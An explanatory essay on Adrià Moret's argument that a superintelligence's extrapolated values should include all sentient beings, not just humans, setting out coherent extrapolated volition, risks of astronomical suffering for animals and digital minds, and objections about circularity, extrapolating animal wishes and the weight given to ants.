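# Adrià Moret on human-centred AI alignment and the risk of suffering for non-humans

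## Whose values a superintelligent AI would follow

The philosopher Adrià Moret argues that the designers of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field) would have strong reasons to make it serve the wishes of all sentient beings, not just humans. An AI that followed only human wishes might cause or allow suffering on an astronomical scale among animals and digital minds (possible minds that run on computer hardware). Moret accepts that other considerations may outweigh this risk.

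Moret made the argument in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), while an independent researcher in Barcelona. By November 2026 Moret was a doctoral student in philosophy at New York University and project lead at the Welfare Alignment Project, part of the university's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. Moret's later papers address more immediate and practical questions. *AI Welfare Risks* (2025) argues that near-future AI systems have a non-negligible chance of having welfare, which AI development and even safety work could harm. *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), written with Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and Soenke Ziesche, calls for AI systems to have a basic concern for animals, and the four replied to critics of the paper in 2026. That year Moret also wrote a policy brief with Jeff Sebo on commitments companies could add to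 the documents that describe how their models should behave, and worked with Derek Shiller and others on a report about consciousness in AI. The report's initial results count against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and the 2023 paper is in any case about future digital minds.

Moret calls a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Moret takes sentience to be enough for this, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, whatever its owner thinks. The argument centres on a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than has occurred on Earth so far. Moret offers pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. For example, a promise to meet a friend is a pro tanto reason to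 leave the house, but a child's fever may outweigh it.

Choosing an AI's values is one half of what AI researchers call the alignment problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical question of how to give an AI values that it will reliably act on from the normative question of which values to give it. Moret calls the normative question the value specification problem. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical question first and add the right values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, is better suited to moral theories that maximise a total than to theories built on rights, so the choice of method may already favour some values over others. Having the AI learn its values by watching people doesn't remove the normative question, because somebody must decide which people it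 watches.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Moret mainly criticises a proposal that tries to avoid writing any particular values into a superintelligent AI. Writing in particular values risks value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent and later moral progress cannot change it. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own ideals, the future might have held many glorious deaths in battle, with no way for anyone to change course. There is no special reason to think that locking in present values would turn out better.

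In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree they want under better conditions than their actual ones. He explained those conditions using the example of a man called Fred.

Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who "knew more" would ask for B, and giving him A doesn't help him. A Fred who "thought faster" would drop his elaborate plan for getting what he wants, because he would see the simple way that he would now need a week's thought to find. The condition that people be more like the people they wish they were is harder. Fred plans to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good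 reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred really wants. Finally, Fred's wishes should be the ones he would reach after growing up further with other people, since a person who works out a morality alone misses what others might have taught him.

None of this happens to the actual Fred. The AI would build a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task requires, and estimate how the wishes in that model would change with new knowledge or another fifty years of life. The results guide the AI, while the people themselves carry on unaltered. (Yudkowsky saw that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Forbidding such models would limit how well the AI could predict any one individual, but might still leave it able to predict what humanity as a whole would agree on.)

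The AI then looks for agreement among the extrapolated wishes, which is the "coherent" part of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It should prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everybody would object to that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favour a different procedure from the one its designers chose, the AI would adopt that procedure instead.

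CEV is extremely ambitious, and Yudkowsky does not recommend it for a first superintelligence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page that Yudkowsky helped write, reserves it for a time when designers are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. Moret grants that CEV avoids locking in today's values and leaves room for moral progress, but objects to its extrapolation base. This is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates, and in CEV it contains all living humans and nobody else.

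### Three decisions that designers cannot hand over

A superintelligence cannot be left to work out for itself who belongs in that base, as Baum (2020) explains in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Any scheme that derives an AI's goals from many individuals needs an answer about standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). An AI could revisit these answers later, but any procedure it used to do so would already have answers built in. Baum compares this to the history of voting. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when an electorate of men voted to give it to them.

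Values are difficult to measure, even in humans. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car designed to copy her driving will speed, while one designed to follow her views on how people ought to drive will save energy. Cows cannot answer questions about their values, and designers who try to infer those values from behaviour or brain scans must make sweeping assumptions about what it is like to be a cow. Combining the values of different individuals is also difficult. Three people can rank three options so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, which leaves no obvious group favourite. Digital minds would add a new difficulty, since anyone able to copy them easily could create enough of them to outvote every biological being.

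The choice of who belongs in the extrapolation base, known as the standing problem, can decide an outcome before any of these puzzles arises. In a hypothetical case, Ana, Ben and Carla share a farm with one pig. Their AI must either keep the pig in a narrow crate, which makes pork cheap, or let it live in a yard. The AI scores how strongly each person would favour the crate after idealisation, giving +2 for Ana, +2 for Ben and −1 for Carla, who feels a little sorry for the pig. If only the three people have standing, the total is +3 and the pig goes into the crate. If the pig also has standing, and its aversion to a life in which it cannot turn around scores −10, the total is −7 and the pig gets the yard, even though the three people's preferences have not changed.

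The numbers are invented and CEV is not a simple sum, but the case shows how the two sides differ. Carla's −1 measures her feelings about the pig, which may be a very poor guide to how things are for the pig. The other two decisions still matter. If the AI counts heads and ignores strength, the vote with the pig included is a 2–2 tie, and the −10 is only as accurate as the method for reading a pig's wishes. Reflection could also change Carla's number. If it had brought her to −5, the human total would have been −1, and the pig would have had its yard even without standing.

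Baum gives a less fanciful example, in which robots manage livestock, as they already do in some places. If these robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuses of factory farming. They could also make them worse, by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals with machines that follow management's priorities. Robots that also learned from the animals might find gentler ways of producing the same food. But they might also conclude that the animals should go free, so giving animals standing can require humans to give something up.

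For a long time, hardly anyone working on AI asked whose values a superintelligent AI would follow. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), Soenke Ziesche noted that the Asilomar principles, a well-known statement by leading AI researchers, call for alignment with human values and do not mention animals. Ziesche argued for giving animals standing, partly because people who want meat, eggs, leather and land are badly placed to speak for them. Moret's proposal, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV), goes further by extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being, including digital minds.

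### Why human wishes might be enough

People who care about animals can still hold the human-only position. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that a wiser humanity might come to see as crimes, and on the Arbital page the main defence of a human base is that it can correct itself. If people would decide, after learning more and thinking longer, that animals deserve protection or even a vote, their extrapolated wishes include this, and the AI will act on it. On this argument, leaving animals out at the start is the cautious choice, because designers who put mammals into the base and turn out to be wrong may make the mistake permanent.

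Even a small group strongly opposed to animal suffering should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence. The farm example supports this argument. If the AI can make pork without a pig, Ana and Ben lose their reason to want the crate. Their scores drop to about zero, and Carla's mild −1 is then enough to rule out the crate.

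A person could also care a great deal about animals' welfare without wanting to give them a share of control over the future. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want after superhuman amounts of reflection. Arbital's example is a world in which the animals outvote the humans, have themselves raised to godlike power and rule over other animals that suffer.

The argument from self-correction depends on Yudkowsky's wider theory of ethics, in which the right thing for a person to do is whatever an idealised version of that person would want. On that theory, if idealised humans would not protect animals, then protecting them was never right. Someone who thinks a pig's pain is bad whatever humans conclude about it has no reason to accept this step. Arbital also concedes that the appeals to possible error and to strange preferences prove too much on their own, since a project's staff could use both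 to justify basing the extrapolation only on themselves. Yudkowsky needs a further argument, about fairness between the people who would have to live with the result, to explain why the base should include all humans and only humans.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar view from a different design. Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from them. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says such a machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences. As Moret reports the argument of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine would still consider animals, because human preferences already include a concern for their well-being, and a machine less short-sighted than people would serve that concern better than people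 do. For example, many shoppers dislike cruelty but buy the cheapest chicken anyway, and an AI that took both facts into account might well do more for chickens than the shoppers do.

Moret also reports Russell's argument that it is hard to justify humans building a machine that cares more about animals than humans do. This has some force, because the people who build and pay for such a machine would be creating something that sometimes overrules them for the sake of beings they value less. But it is no assurance that humans care much about animals, and if they care only a little, an AI that faithfully represents their concern will also care only a little.

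Yudkowsky has never treated that amount as guaranteed. In the 2004 essay, he considers a humanity in which only 20% are kind, even after extrapolation. The rest might back a rule that anyone with computing power may do as they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The voters would give up nothing under this rule, so it would pass. Yudkowsky called this outcome "a real possibility" under CEV as it then stood. The Arbital page describes a similar problem, in which a 90% majority enjoys godlike power over artificial people so much that even a strongly opposed minority cannot stop them.

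The influence of determined minorities can also work against the victims. Arbital borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates bargain over the future, each using their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. In Bostrom's original version, if the talks fail, a lottery makes one participant dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with the lottery when 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone else. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this rules out the lottery as a starting point.

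Arbital offers a check against the selfish majority. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of those who contributed to the project and let them accept or reject, without amendment, what humanity's CEV recommends. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity's CEV again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power, and the contributors would vote again. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might well stop the torture of artificial people if the contributors object to it, but the contributors are also human, and the artificial people have no vote at any stage.

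## Why Moret thinks human-only alignment risks astronomical suffering

CEV would give no vote to the animals and digital minds that have to live with its results. Moret argues that leaving them out is unjustified, and also more dangerous than leaving out some humans would be. The argument has seven steps:

1. There are strong moral reasons against extrapolating the wishes of only some humans when an AI could extrapolate everyone's, because the people left out would count only as far as the others cared about them.
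2. Sentient non-humans are moral patients too, and CEV leaves them out in the same way.
3. So there are strong reasons to include them, if designers are able to.
4. Even after idealisation, humans would probably neglect non-humans more than one group of humans would neglect another.
5. A civilisation with a superintelligence would have several ways to make non-humans suffer in astronomical numbers, and non-humans are easier victims than humans.
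6. Suffering on that scale would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters a great deal, provided the chance is not negligible.
7. So the reasons to include non-humans are very strong, though other reasons may still outweigh them.

### The chief executive and the men

Moret points out that we would reject a superintelligence that extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive of the first lab to build one, or only those of men, if we could have one that covered all humans. Either version might still turn out well. After learning more and thinking for longer, the executive might decide that everybody's interests matter equally, and the AI would act on that. But a woman in a world run on men's extrapolated wishes would depend on how much men turned out to care about her, and there is a real chance that they wouldn't care enough.

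This is a good reply to the claim that CEV will correct itself. The chief executive could say the same about everyone outside the office, and hardly anybody would be reassured. The comparison only requires that CEV might go badly for animals and that including them would make this less likely.

Moret grants that CEV plausibly avoids locking in today's values, but it still fixes in advance whose wishes the AI consults.

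CEV fixes only the initial electorate. Yudkowsky suggested that, because CEV can rewrite itself, the majority might choose to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" at the next rewriting. But only humans would take part in that decision, and they could also use the same power to shrink the electorate. For example, Yudkowsky's selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise everybody else. Moret's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, since non-humans might be included eventually, but only if humans allowed it.

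The opposite worry, raised on Arbital, is that including mammals in the base could make a mistake permanent. This has some merit, because mammals already in the base would have a say in whether to remove them, while those outside it have no say in whether they are added. Starting with only humans is therefore easier to reverse, but it does nothing for animals or digital minds that suffer before the humans change their minds.

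### Would idealised humans neglect other beings?

Moret argues that non-humans are at greater risk than excluded humans, citing psychological research on speciesism, the tendency to give beings less weight because of their species. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. Pigs are socially and mentally more distant from most people than any human stranger is, and digital minds that nobody has built yet are even more distant.

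The other evidence is factory farming. Moret asks the reader to imagine a world in which men had treated women as humans treat farmed animals, and on the same scale, making their lives unbearable and killing almost all of them before adulthood. Anyone in that world would be much more worried about an AI that followed only men's extrapolated wishes. By the same reasoning, we should be more worried about CEV because of what humans have done to animals for what Moret considers an almost negligible pleasure of taste.

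It should, but how much more depends on how closely present behaviour tracks idealised wishes. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that idealised humans would neglect animals. Suppose also that a species of that sort has a 90% chance of developing factory farming, while a species whose idealised members would care about animals has a 60% chance. On learning that humans have factory farms, this person should raise the 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the caring species has an 85% chance of going through a factory-farming period as well, the figure rises only to about 21%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

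There are reasons to think the second case is closer to the truth. Slavery once seemed normal to societies whose descendants find it horrifying. People buy factory-farmed meat out of habit, because it is cheap, or because they know little about how the animals live, and CEV is supposed to correct for these influences. In answer to a different objection, Moret says that extrapolated minds would "necessarily have better justified, more coherent, and reasonable ethical views" than ours. If the better-justified view is that pigs matter, as Moret believes, then idealised humans should neglect them less than actual humans do.

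This weakens the neglect premise but doesn't refute it. Moret also says that CEV might not arrive at the moral truth, even if there is one. And people can believe that animals matter while wanting things that hurt them, as factory farming fairly clearly suggests. Most people who eat chicken have nothing against chickens, but they give the birds' suffering very little weight against a small benefit to themselves. A superintelligence could provide this benefit by making meat without animals, but people might still want other things that hurt them.

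*Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, an essay about what happens to animals if a superintelligence turns out well for humans, suggests two reasons why some animal suffering might continue. Even after reflection, some people might want to keep parts of the Earth in their natural state, and others might want to live a pastoral life among real, unmodified animals. CEV is supposed not to interfere where people merely differ in their tastes, so it might allow both. The argument that a small, determined minority could protect animals is weaker here than in the case of pork, because the minority's opponents would be giving up something they love. Still, the essay predicts that happy animals would vastly outnumber suffering ones, and that most people would trade the suffering away for things they valued more. This supports a worry about some continuing suffering much better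 than a worry about an astronomical amount.

### Four routes to astronomical suffering

Moret describes several ways in which a human-centred civilisation could produce suffering on a cosmic scale. They all assume that the civilisation would settle space or run an enormous amount of computation. This seems likely enough with a superintelligence in charge, but it is a forecast.

One way humans could cause astronomical suffering is by spreading wildlife beyond Earth. People who value life for its own sake, or who find nature beautiful, might seed other planets with organisms or reshape them to support ecosystems. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could also start evolution elsewhere by accident. This would be bad if wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, which Moret thinks plausible. Many species have far more young than can survive. If a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs in a lifetime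 and the population stays level, about 1,998 of the offspring die before they breed. It is very uncertain how many of them feel anything before they die, and whether suffering outweighs happiness in wild lives overall.

This route doesn't require conscious machines, because animals already exist and some people love wild nature. The accidental version, in which stray microbes evolve into sentient animals, is less convincing because that would take a very long time and a superintelligence would almost certainly notice the animals. If it let them suffer, that would be because the wishes guiding it didn't rule this out.

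Suffering could also arise inside the AI. A superintelligence might run huge numbers of subprograms, such as simulated scientists or overseers for its robots, and some of these might be sentient. Evolution seems to have produced pain because pain steers behaviour usefully, and Moret suggests that an AI optimising its own workings might do the same. This route is the most speculative. It requires that software can feel and that suffering controls it better than a painless signal would, and a superintelligence might well find a painless signal that works as well.

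An AI might also cause suffering by simulating human history, natural environments or alternative paths of evolution for research, if the people and animals in the simulations were detailed enough to suffer. A simulation of the past would then repeat its famines and factory farms. The AI might also simulate kinds of mind very unlike any that evolved on Earth. This risk also depends on software being able to feel, but the suffering need not be useful to the AI, since it would be part of whatever was simulated.

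Finally, people might create digital minds to hurt them, for entertainment or out of sadism. Yudkowsky's selfish majority might vote to allow this, though it may sound the most far-fetched of the four outcomes. Idealisation should do more to prevent this outcome than the others, since it could only happen if some people still wanted to be cruel after reflection and enough others didn't mind.

These routes differ in how far anyone intends the suffering. A sadist wants it, a historian running simulations may know about it and carry on, and an engineer may have no idea that a subprogram feels anything. CEV should help most with ignorance, because it extrapolates what people would want if they knew more. The more worrying cases are those in which people know about the suffering, or suspect it, and do not care enough to stop.

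### Why non-humans are easier victims

Even if humans cared no less about non-humans than about each other, Moret thinks non-humans would be more likely to suffer in astronomical numbers.

Digital minds are easy to copy. Forty doublings turn one program into about a trillion, and each copy needs only hardware to run on. Humans, by contrast, need a couple of decades and a lot of food to raise each new generation.

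Suffering populations of wild animals or digital minds can also continue without upkeep, because predators keep hunting and programs keep running when left alone. Humans in the same position would try to overthrow whoever was responsible, improve their own lives, stop having children or kill themselves, so somebody would have to keep intervening to stop them.

Non-human suffering is also harder to detect. A human can say that something hurts, but it may remain unclear whether an insect or an unfamiliar digital mind feels anything. People who would stop a practice if they were sure it caused suffering might therefore continue it.

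These differences are plausible, but not all of them separate humans from non-humans. Moret compares non-humans with biological humans, but a human mind running on a computer would be as easy to copy as any other program. A very capable digital mind might also resist as fiercely as a person would. The beings most at risk are therefore those that someone can easily copy or can ignore without serious consequences, including some that were once human.

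### How likely, and how bad?

Moret puts no number on the chance of astronomical suffering under CEV, claiming only that it is not negligible. Moret argues that the outcome would be so bad that it needn't be likely to matter. A rough estimate can be drawn from *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* (Dickens 2026). Dickens had long expected CEV to recognise factory farming and wild animal suffering as serious wrongs, but now gives something like CEV an 80% chance of being good for animals. The other 20% includes futures that are bad for animals without being astronomically bad. If one in twenty of the futures in that 20% involved astronomical suffering, the overall chance would be 1%, which is far from negligible for an outcome this bad.

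Dickens gives only a 50% chance that AI aligned with today's techniques would be good for animals, and notes that those techniques are unrelated to CEV. Moret says similar arguments apply to many other proposals for having a superintelligence learn its values. By Dickens's estimate, present methods are riskier for animals than CEV.

One of Moret's supporting points partly weakens the argument. To show how bad s-risks are, Moret quotes the view that nearly all plausible value systems give reason to avoid them. But CEV is designed to act on wishes that nearly everyone shares. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, although later in the same essay he treats this as a rule humanity might adopt, not one that CEV should start with. If the quoted view is right, CEV should be fairly good at ruling out astronomical suffering that people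 recognise. The danger is greatest where they don't recognise it, or where they think it is bad but not bad enough to give up what causes it.

### Does the argument assume what it needs to prove?

Roger Dearnaley, who has written a series of essays on AI and ethics, objected that Moret's argument is circular. An animal's pain gives designers a reason to include the animal only if they already believe that animals have moral standing, which is what they are trying to decide. Someone could consistently hold that only human pain matters, or only men's. Dearnaley doubts that logic can settle such disagreements. He thinks people have to choose between ethical systems by asking how they feel about the societies each would produce.

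Moret replied that the paper assumes that sentient non-humans deserve moral consideration and that s-risks are bad, then argues that this gives designers reasons to put non-humans in the extrapolation base. The argument isn't circular, because many people accept the assumptions but reject the conclusion, including those who think that following human wishes would protect animals well enough. But it won't persuade someone who thinks that animals don't matter.

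Moret bases the assumption itself on how widely philosophers now accept that sentience is enough for moral standing. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, likewise describes it as common to think that all and only sentient beings deserve moral concern, though Moret needs only the claim that all of them do. But *Ethics without sentience* summarises an argument by the philosopher François Kammerer that if minds are nothing more than material processes, as Kammerer thinks likely, then sentience is a doubtful basis for ethics. Dearnaley said that Plato, Aquinas, Hobbes and Nietzsche would all have objected to giving ants the same consideration as humans. That may well be true, but the argument so far requires only that ants get some consideration if they are sentient.

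A commenter called simon asked why humans should build an AI that protects animals if they would not want to protect animals even after reflection. Moret seems to be asking people to act on values they would not hold even at their wisest, and a religious believer could just as well demand that the AI follow their religion.

According to simon, people have a practical reason to include all humans that does not extend to animals. Humans can cooperate on an AI or fight over it, so they have reason to promise one another that nobody will be left out. The promise covers even the Sentinelese, an isolated people with no influence over AI, because excluding them would make other weak members of the coalition fear being excluded too. If this is the only reason for including everyone, the comparison with the chief executive fails, since animals cannot join the coalition or threaten to leave it.

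Moret answered that a lab confident of getting away with excluding everyone else would then have no reason to include them. This is a strong reply, since most people think a child belongs in the base because of what could happen to the child, even if nobody else felt threatened by the child's exclusion. But simon can accept the consequence, and Moret's reply gives no further reason to reject it.

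Moret takes no side on where moral reasons come from. Moret presents SCEV as the most desirable goal for an AI, not as a theory of goodness, and says the paper's arguments work whether or not moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants. Moret told simon that people can do practical ethics without settling this, just as they can do physics without a complete theory of knowledge.

That is usually true, but complete neutrality isn't possible here. If "wrong" meant "what idealised humanity would reject", CEV could never wrong an animal by faithfully following idealised human wishes, because those wishes would determine what was wrong. Moret therefore has to reject this definition. On Yudkowsky's own theory, however, what is right for each person depends on that person's idealised wishes, not on those of humanity as a whole. Someone whose idealised self would protect pigs, but who expects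 the majority's not to, has a reason even on this theory to want pigs in the base from the start, though the theory gives the majority no reason to agree.

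## Including every sentient being: how it would work and whether it could

Moret keeps CEV's method and changes only whose wishes go into it, so that pigs and all other sentient beings are included from the start. A superintelligence that followed sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV) would try to fulfil what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think about it in better conditions. This covers every sentient being the AI could affect, including those that don't exist yet.

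Beings that don't exist yet have no minds to model, so Moret proposes that at each moment the AI do whatever it expects will best fulfil the extrapolated wishes of the sentient beings that exist then. Almost anything it does will change who exists next, and when new beings appear, the AI adds their wishes to the base and decides again. For example, if settlers take rabbits to another planet, the rabbits born there join the base as soon as they can feel anything.

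### Newcomers to the base

It might seem fairer to count everyone who would exist after an action. Moret rejects this because it would reward the AI for mass-producing minds that are easy to please. Suppose the world contains ten beings. The AI can look after them well, which scores 8 for each, or neglect them and run 1,000 simple programs that each want only to see a counter reach 7, and score 1 when it does. If the AI counts everyone who would exist afterwards, the first plan scores 80 and the second scores 1,000, so the ten get nothing. Under Moret's rule, only the ten have a say when the AI chooses. The scores are then 80 and 0, and the AI never makes the programs. (SCEV is no more a simple sum than CEV is, but the incentive would be similar.)

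Moret says this solves the problem, because the idealised wishes of the ten would take into account that any new minds will join the base. That claim is a little too strong, because the rule stops the AI from making minds to raise its own score but doesn't solve Baum's problem of people copying digital minds to outvote everyone else. If somebody ran a billion copies before the AI took charge, every copy that might be sentient would be in the base from the start.

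The rule also gives existing members a reason to be selective about newcomers, who dilute their influence. They might want the AI to create only minds that will agree with them, or to stop admitting newcomers. If SCEV could rewrite itself, as CEV can, one generation could exclude the next from the base. If it couldn't, its designers would have made their own membership rule permanent.

Another difficulty is that victims' wishes can protect them only once they exist. Moret accepts that idealised humans might still want to spread wildlife or run cruel simulations, and that the AI might start to do so. Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly stop once the victims existed and their wishes counted. With digital minds, even a short delay could be terrible. If a trillion copies each suffer for one second before the AI reacts, the total is about 32,000 years of suffering. This is still tiny compared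 with an s-risk, which could go on for millions of years.

Such delays might be rare. A sadist has little reason to ask for torture knowing that the AI will end it as soon as it begins. Today's wild animals would be in the base from the start, and their idealised selves might well object to spreading lives like theirs to other planets. Digital minds, however, would have nobody like them in the base until someone built the first ones.

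### What would an idealised squirrel want?

All this assumes that an AI can work out what an animal would want after long reflection. Moret argues that if an AI can model human minds and estimate how their wishes would change, it can probably do the same for simpler minds. Moret expects an AI could make at least a rough estimate for digital minds unlike any that exist now, and thinks partial success would be much better than not trying.

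Some recent work on alignment does not assume that extrapolation would work. *Position* (2026) points out that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes instead to hold AI to a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint that an AI could extrapolate. These doubts apply to CEV as much as to SCEV, so they are no reason to prefer the human-only version. If extrapolation worked for humans but failed for other animals, that would be a reason to prefer it.

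Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might be able to include every sentient being. A squirrel's brain is probably easier to model than a human's, but its wishes may be harder to extrapolate. A squirrel that knew more would know where its neighbours had buried their nuts and which gardens had cats, and if it thought faster, it would plan better for the winter. Its wishes would still be recognisably a squirrel's. But CEV also depends on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, and as far as anyone knows, squirrels have no wishes about what sort of squirrel to be.

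To find out what a squirrel would want done with other planets, the AI would have to add language, abstract thought and an interest in distant things to its model of the squirrel. One way of doing this might produce a squirrel that wants to protect all squirrels, and another a squirrel that wants to cover the galaxy in oak trees. There are many other ways, and nothing about the actual squirrel settles which is right, so whoever designed the extrapolation would partly determine the answer.

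Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the extrapolation would supply the missing abilities in both cases. That is true, and a human after a million years of reflection might be very strange too. But people have opinions about how they would like to change, and these can guide the extrapolation. A newborn baby has no such opinions, and most people would still want it in the base. The AI can look at how babies normally grow up, but this approach doesn't work for squirrels, which don't normally develop the ability to reason philosophically.

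Moret's more helpful point here is that every sentient being at least desires, in the broadest sense, to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. A squirrel's wish not to be in agony should survive any sensible extrapolation, and the argument about s-risks depends on little more than that. But if this is the only part of an idealised squirrel's wishes that anyone can trust, the AI could give weight to how squirrels' lives feel to them without working out how an idealised squirrel would want the universe to be run. That proposal would be more modest than SCEV and, I think, more defensible.

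The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a different worry about extrapolation. He fears that replacing our values with those of a vastly improved humanity would amount to replacing us. Moret answers that the AI would alter only its models of people, and that if actual people or animals were later enhanced, this could happen gradually enough for them to survive as the same individuals. That answers the claim that we would cease to exist, but people might still dislike living under values so far from their own. Moret sees that distance as part of the purpose of extrapolation.

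### Beings that may not feel anything

Designers would have to decide whether to include ants without knowing whether ants feel anything. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, even though some may turn out not to be, because he thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to do something that might hurt someone.

The AI would include every sentient being's interests but give some more weight than others. In a passage that was cut from the published paper and that Moret posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the strength its interests would have if it were. Suppose a shrimp has a 40% chance of being sentient, and its interest in avoiding an injury would, if it were sentient, be a tenth as strong as a human's. The AI would then give that interest 4% of the weight of the human's. Moret adds that anyone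 setting these probabilities should allow for humanity's long record of denying that other beings' interests matter.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), including Moret, made a first attempt at a systematic estimate in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They took 13 views of what consciousness is, from established scientific theories to looser ideas, and linked them to 206 indicators that a system might show. They started each system at a one-in-six probability of being conscious and updated it on the indicators, using expert surveys for language models and chickens. The median fell to 0.08 for the leading language models of 2024 and rose to 0.49 for chickens. The evidence against consciousness was much weaker for the language models than for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which ended at 0.006.

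Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which they chose to make differences between systems easy to see. They have more confidence in their estimate of how much the evidence should change people's views. The evidence was about 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not, so someone who started at 50% should end up at roughly 30%, and someone who started at 1% at roughly 0.4%. Under Moret's weighting, the first person would give a language model about 70 times as much influence as the second. SCEV therefore needs the kind of figure that Shiller and colleagues decline to endorse. It also needs a probability of sentience, which could be lower, since a system might be conscious without anything feeling good or bad to it.

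These questions may come up well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Moret's case for near-future AI welfare in *AI Welfare Risks* covers every major theory of well-being, including those on which only pleasure and pain matter. Moret also warns against mistakenly attributing welfare to systems that have none. Under SCEV, that mistake would give a share of the future to programs that feel nothing.

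### Twenty quadrillion ants

Roger Dearnaley, who had called Moret's argument circular, also objected that small animals would outweigh everyone else. There are about 20 quadrillion ants and 8 billion humans, or 2.5 million ants per person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ant has a 0.1 chance of being sentient and that its interests, if it is, are 0.001 times as strong as a human's. Each ant then counts for 0.0001 of a person, and all the ants together count for 2 trillion people, 250 times the human total.

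With the same probability of sentience, ants would have as much influence as humanity if their interests were about four millionths as strong as ours. Nobody knows enough about ants to say whether a thousandth or four millionths is closer to the truth, but the figure chosen determines whether ants or humans have more influence over the future.

Moret replied that the AI would follow the wishes ants would have after reflection, not their current ones. Moret agreed that ants or dust mites might take over without this extrapolation. With it, the AI would look for the outcome that best reconciled everyone's wishes, and would let humans die out only if it were physically impossible to find a better outcome for them. Moret thought this unlikely but still worrying, and told Dearnaley that his comments had "lowered my credence in favour of implementing SCEV all things considered". Moret still thought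 the pro tanto reasons held.

The reply depends on idealised ants being considerate, or at least easy to satisfy. But Moret doesn't trust idealised humans to be considerate enough towards ants, so it is odd to trust idealised ants more. Humans would at least have votes of their own, unlike animals under CEV, but in this example those votes would carry only 0.4% of the total weight.

Dearnaley returned to the problem in *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals?*, posted in December 2023. About a decade earlier, he had spent much of a year trying to design an ethical system that gave weight to all sentient animals, and given up. One idea is to favour cleverer animals by giving each a weight equal to the logarithm of its number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human then gets about 14 and an ant about 8, so the combined weight of all ants is still more than a million times that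 of all humans.

Dearnaley found only one weighting that favours neither small animals nor large ones, which is to weight each animal in proportion to the resources it needs. An ant needs about a ten-millionth of what a person needs, so if the AI spent a million dollars a year on each person, it would spend ten cents on each ant. Dearnaley admits that this weighting has no moral justification and that he chose it to get the result he wanted.

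He wanted it because an AI that tried to maximise total satisfaction might replace people with ants, a problem he thinks is worse than being outvoted. The resources that keep one person comfortable could support millions of ants, and at the illustrative weight of 0.0001, ten million ants count for as much as 1,000 people. The AI might later replace the ants with something even smaller.

Moret's rule about time partly protects SCEV from this problem. Ants that don't exist yet have no say, so the AI has no reason to breed them unless the beings already in the base want more ants. But the ants that exist now could still outvote us over land and food.

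Dearnaley concludes that, for now, animals should have moral weight only to the extent that humans care about them. This is the human-only position again, with the risks that Moret describes. It also avoids the ant problem only by denying that ants count for their own sake. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, raises the same possibility that the interests of insects or AI systems could together outweigh those of humanity. So anyone who bases moral standing on sentience has this problem, whether or not they want to build SCEV. Philosophers can leave it unsolved for now, but people building SCEV would have to assign a numerical weight to these interests.

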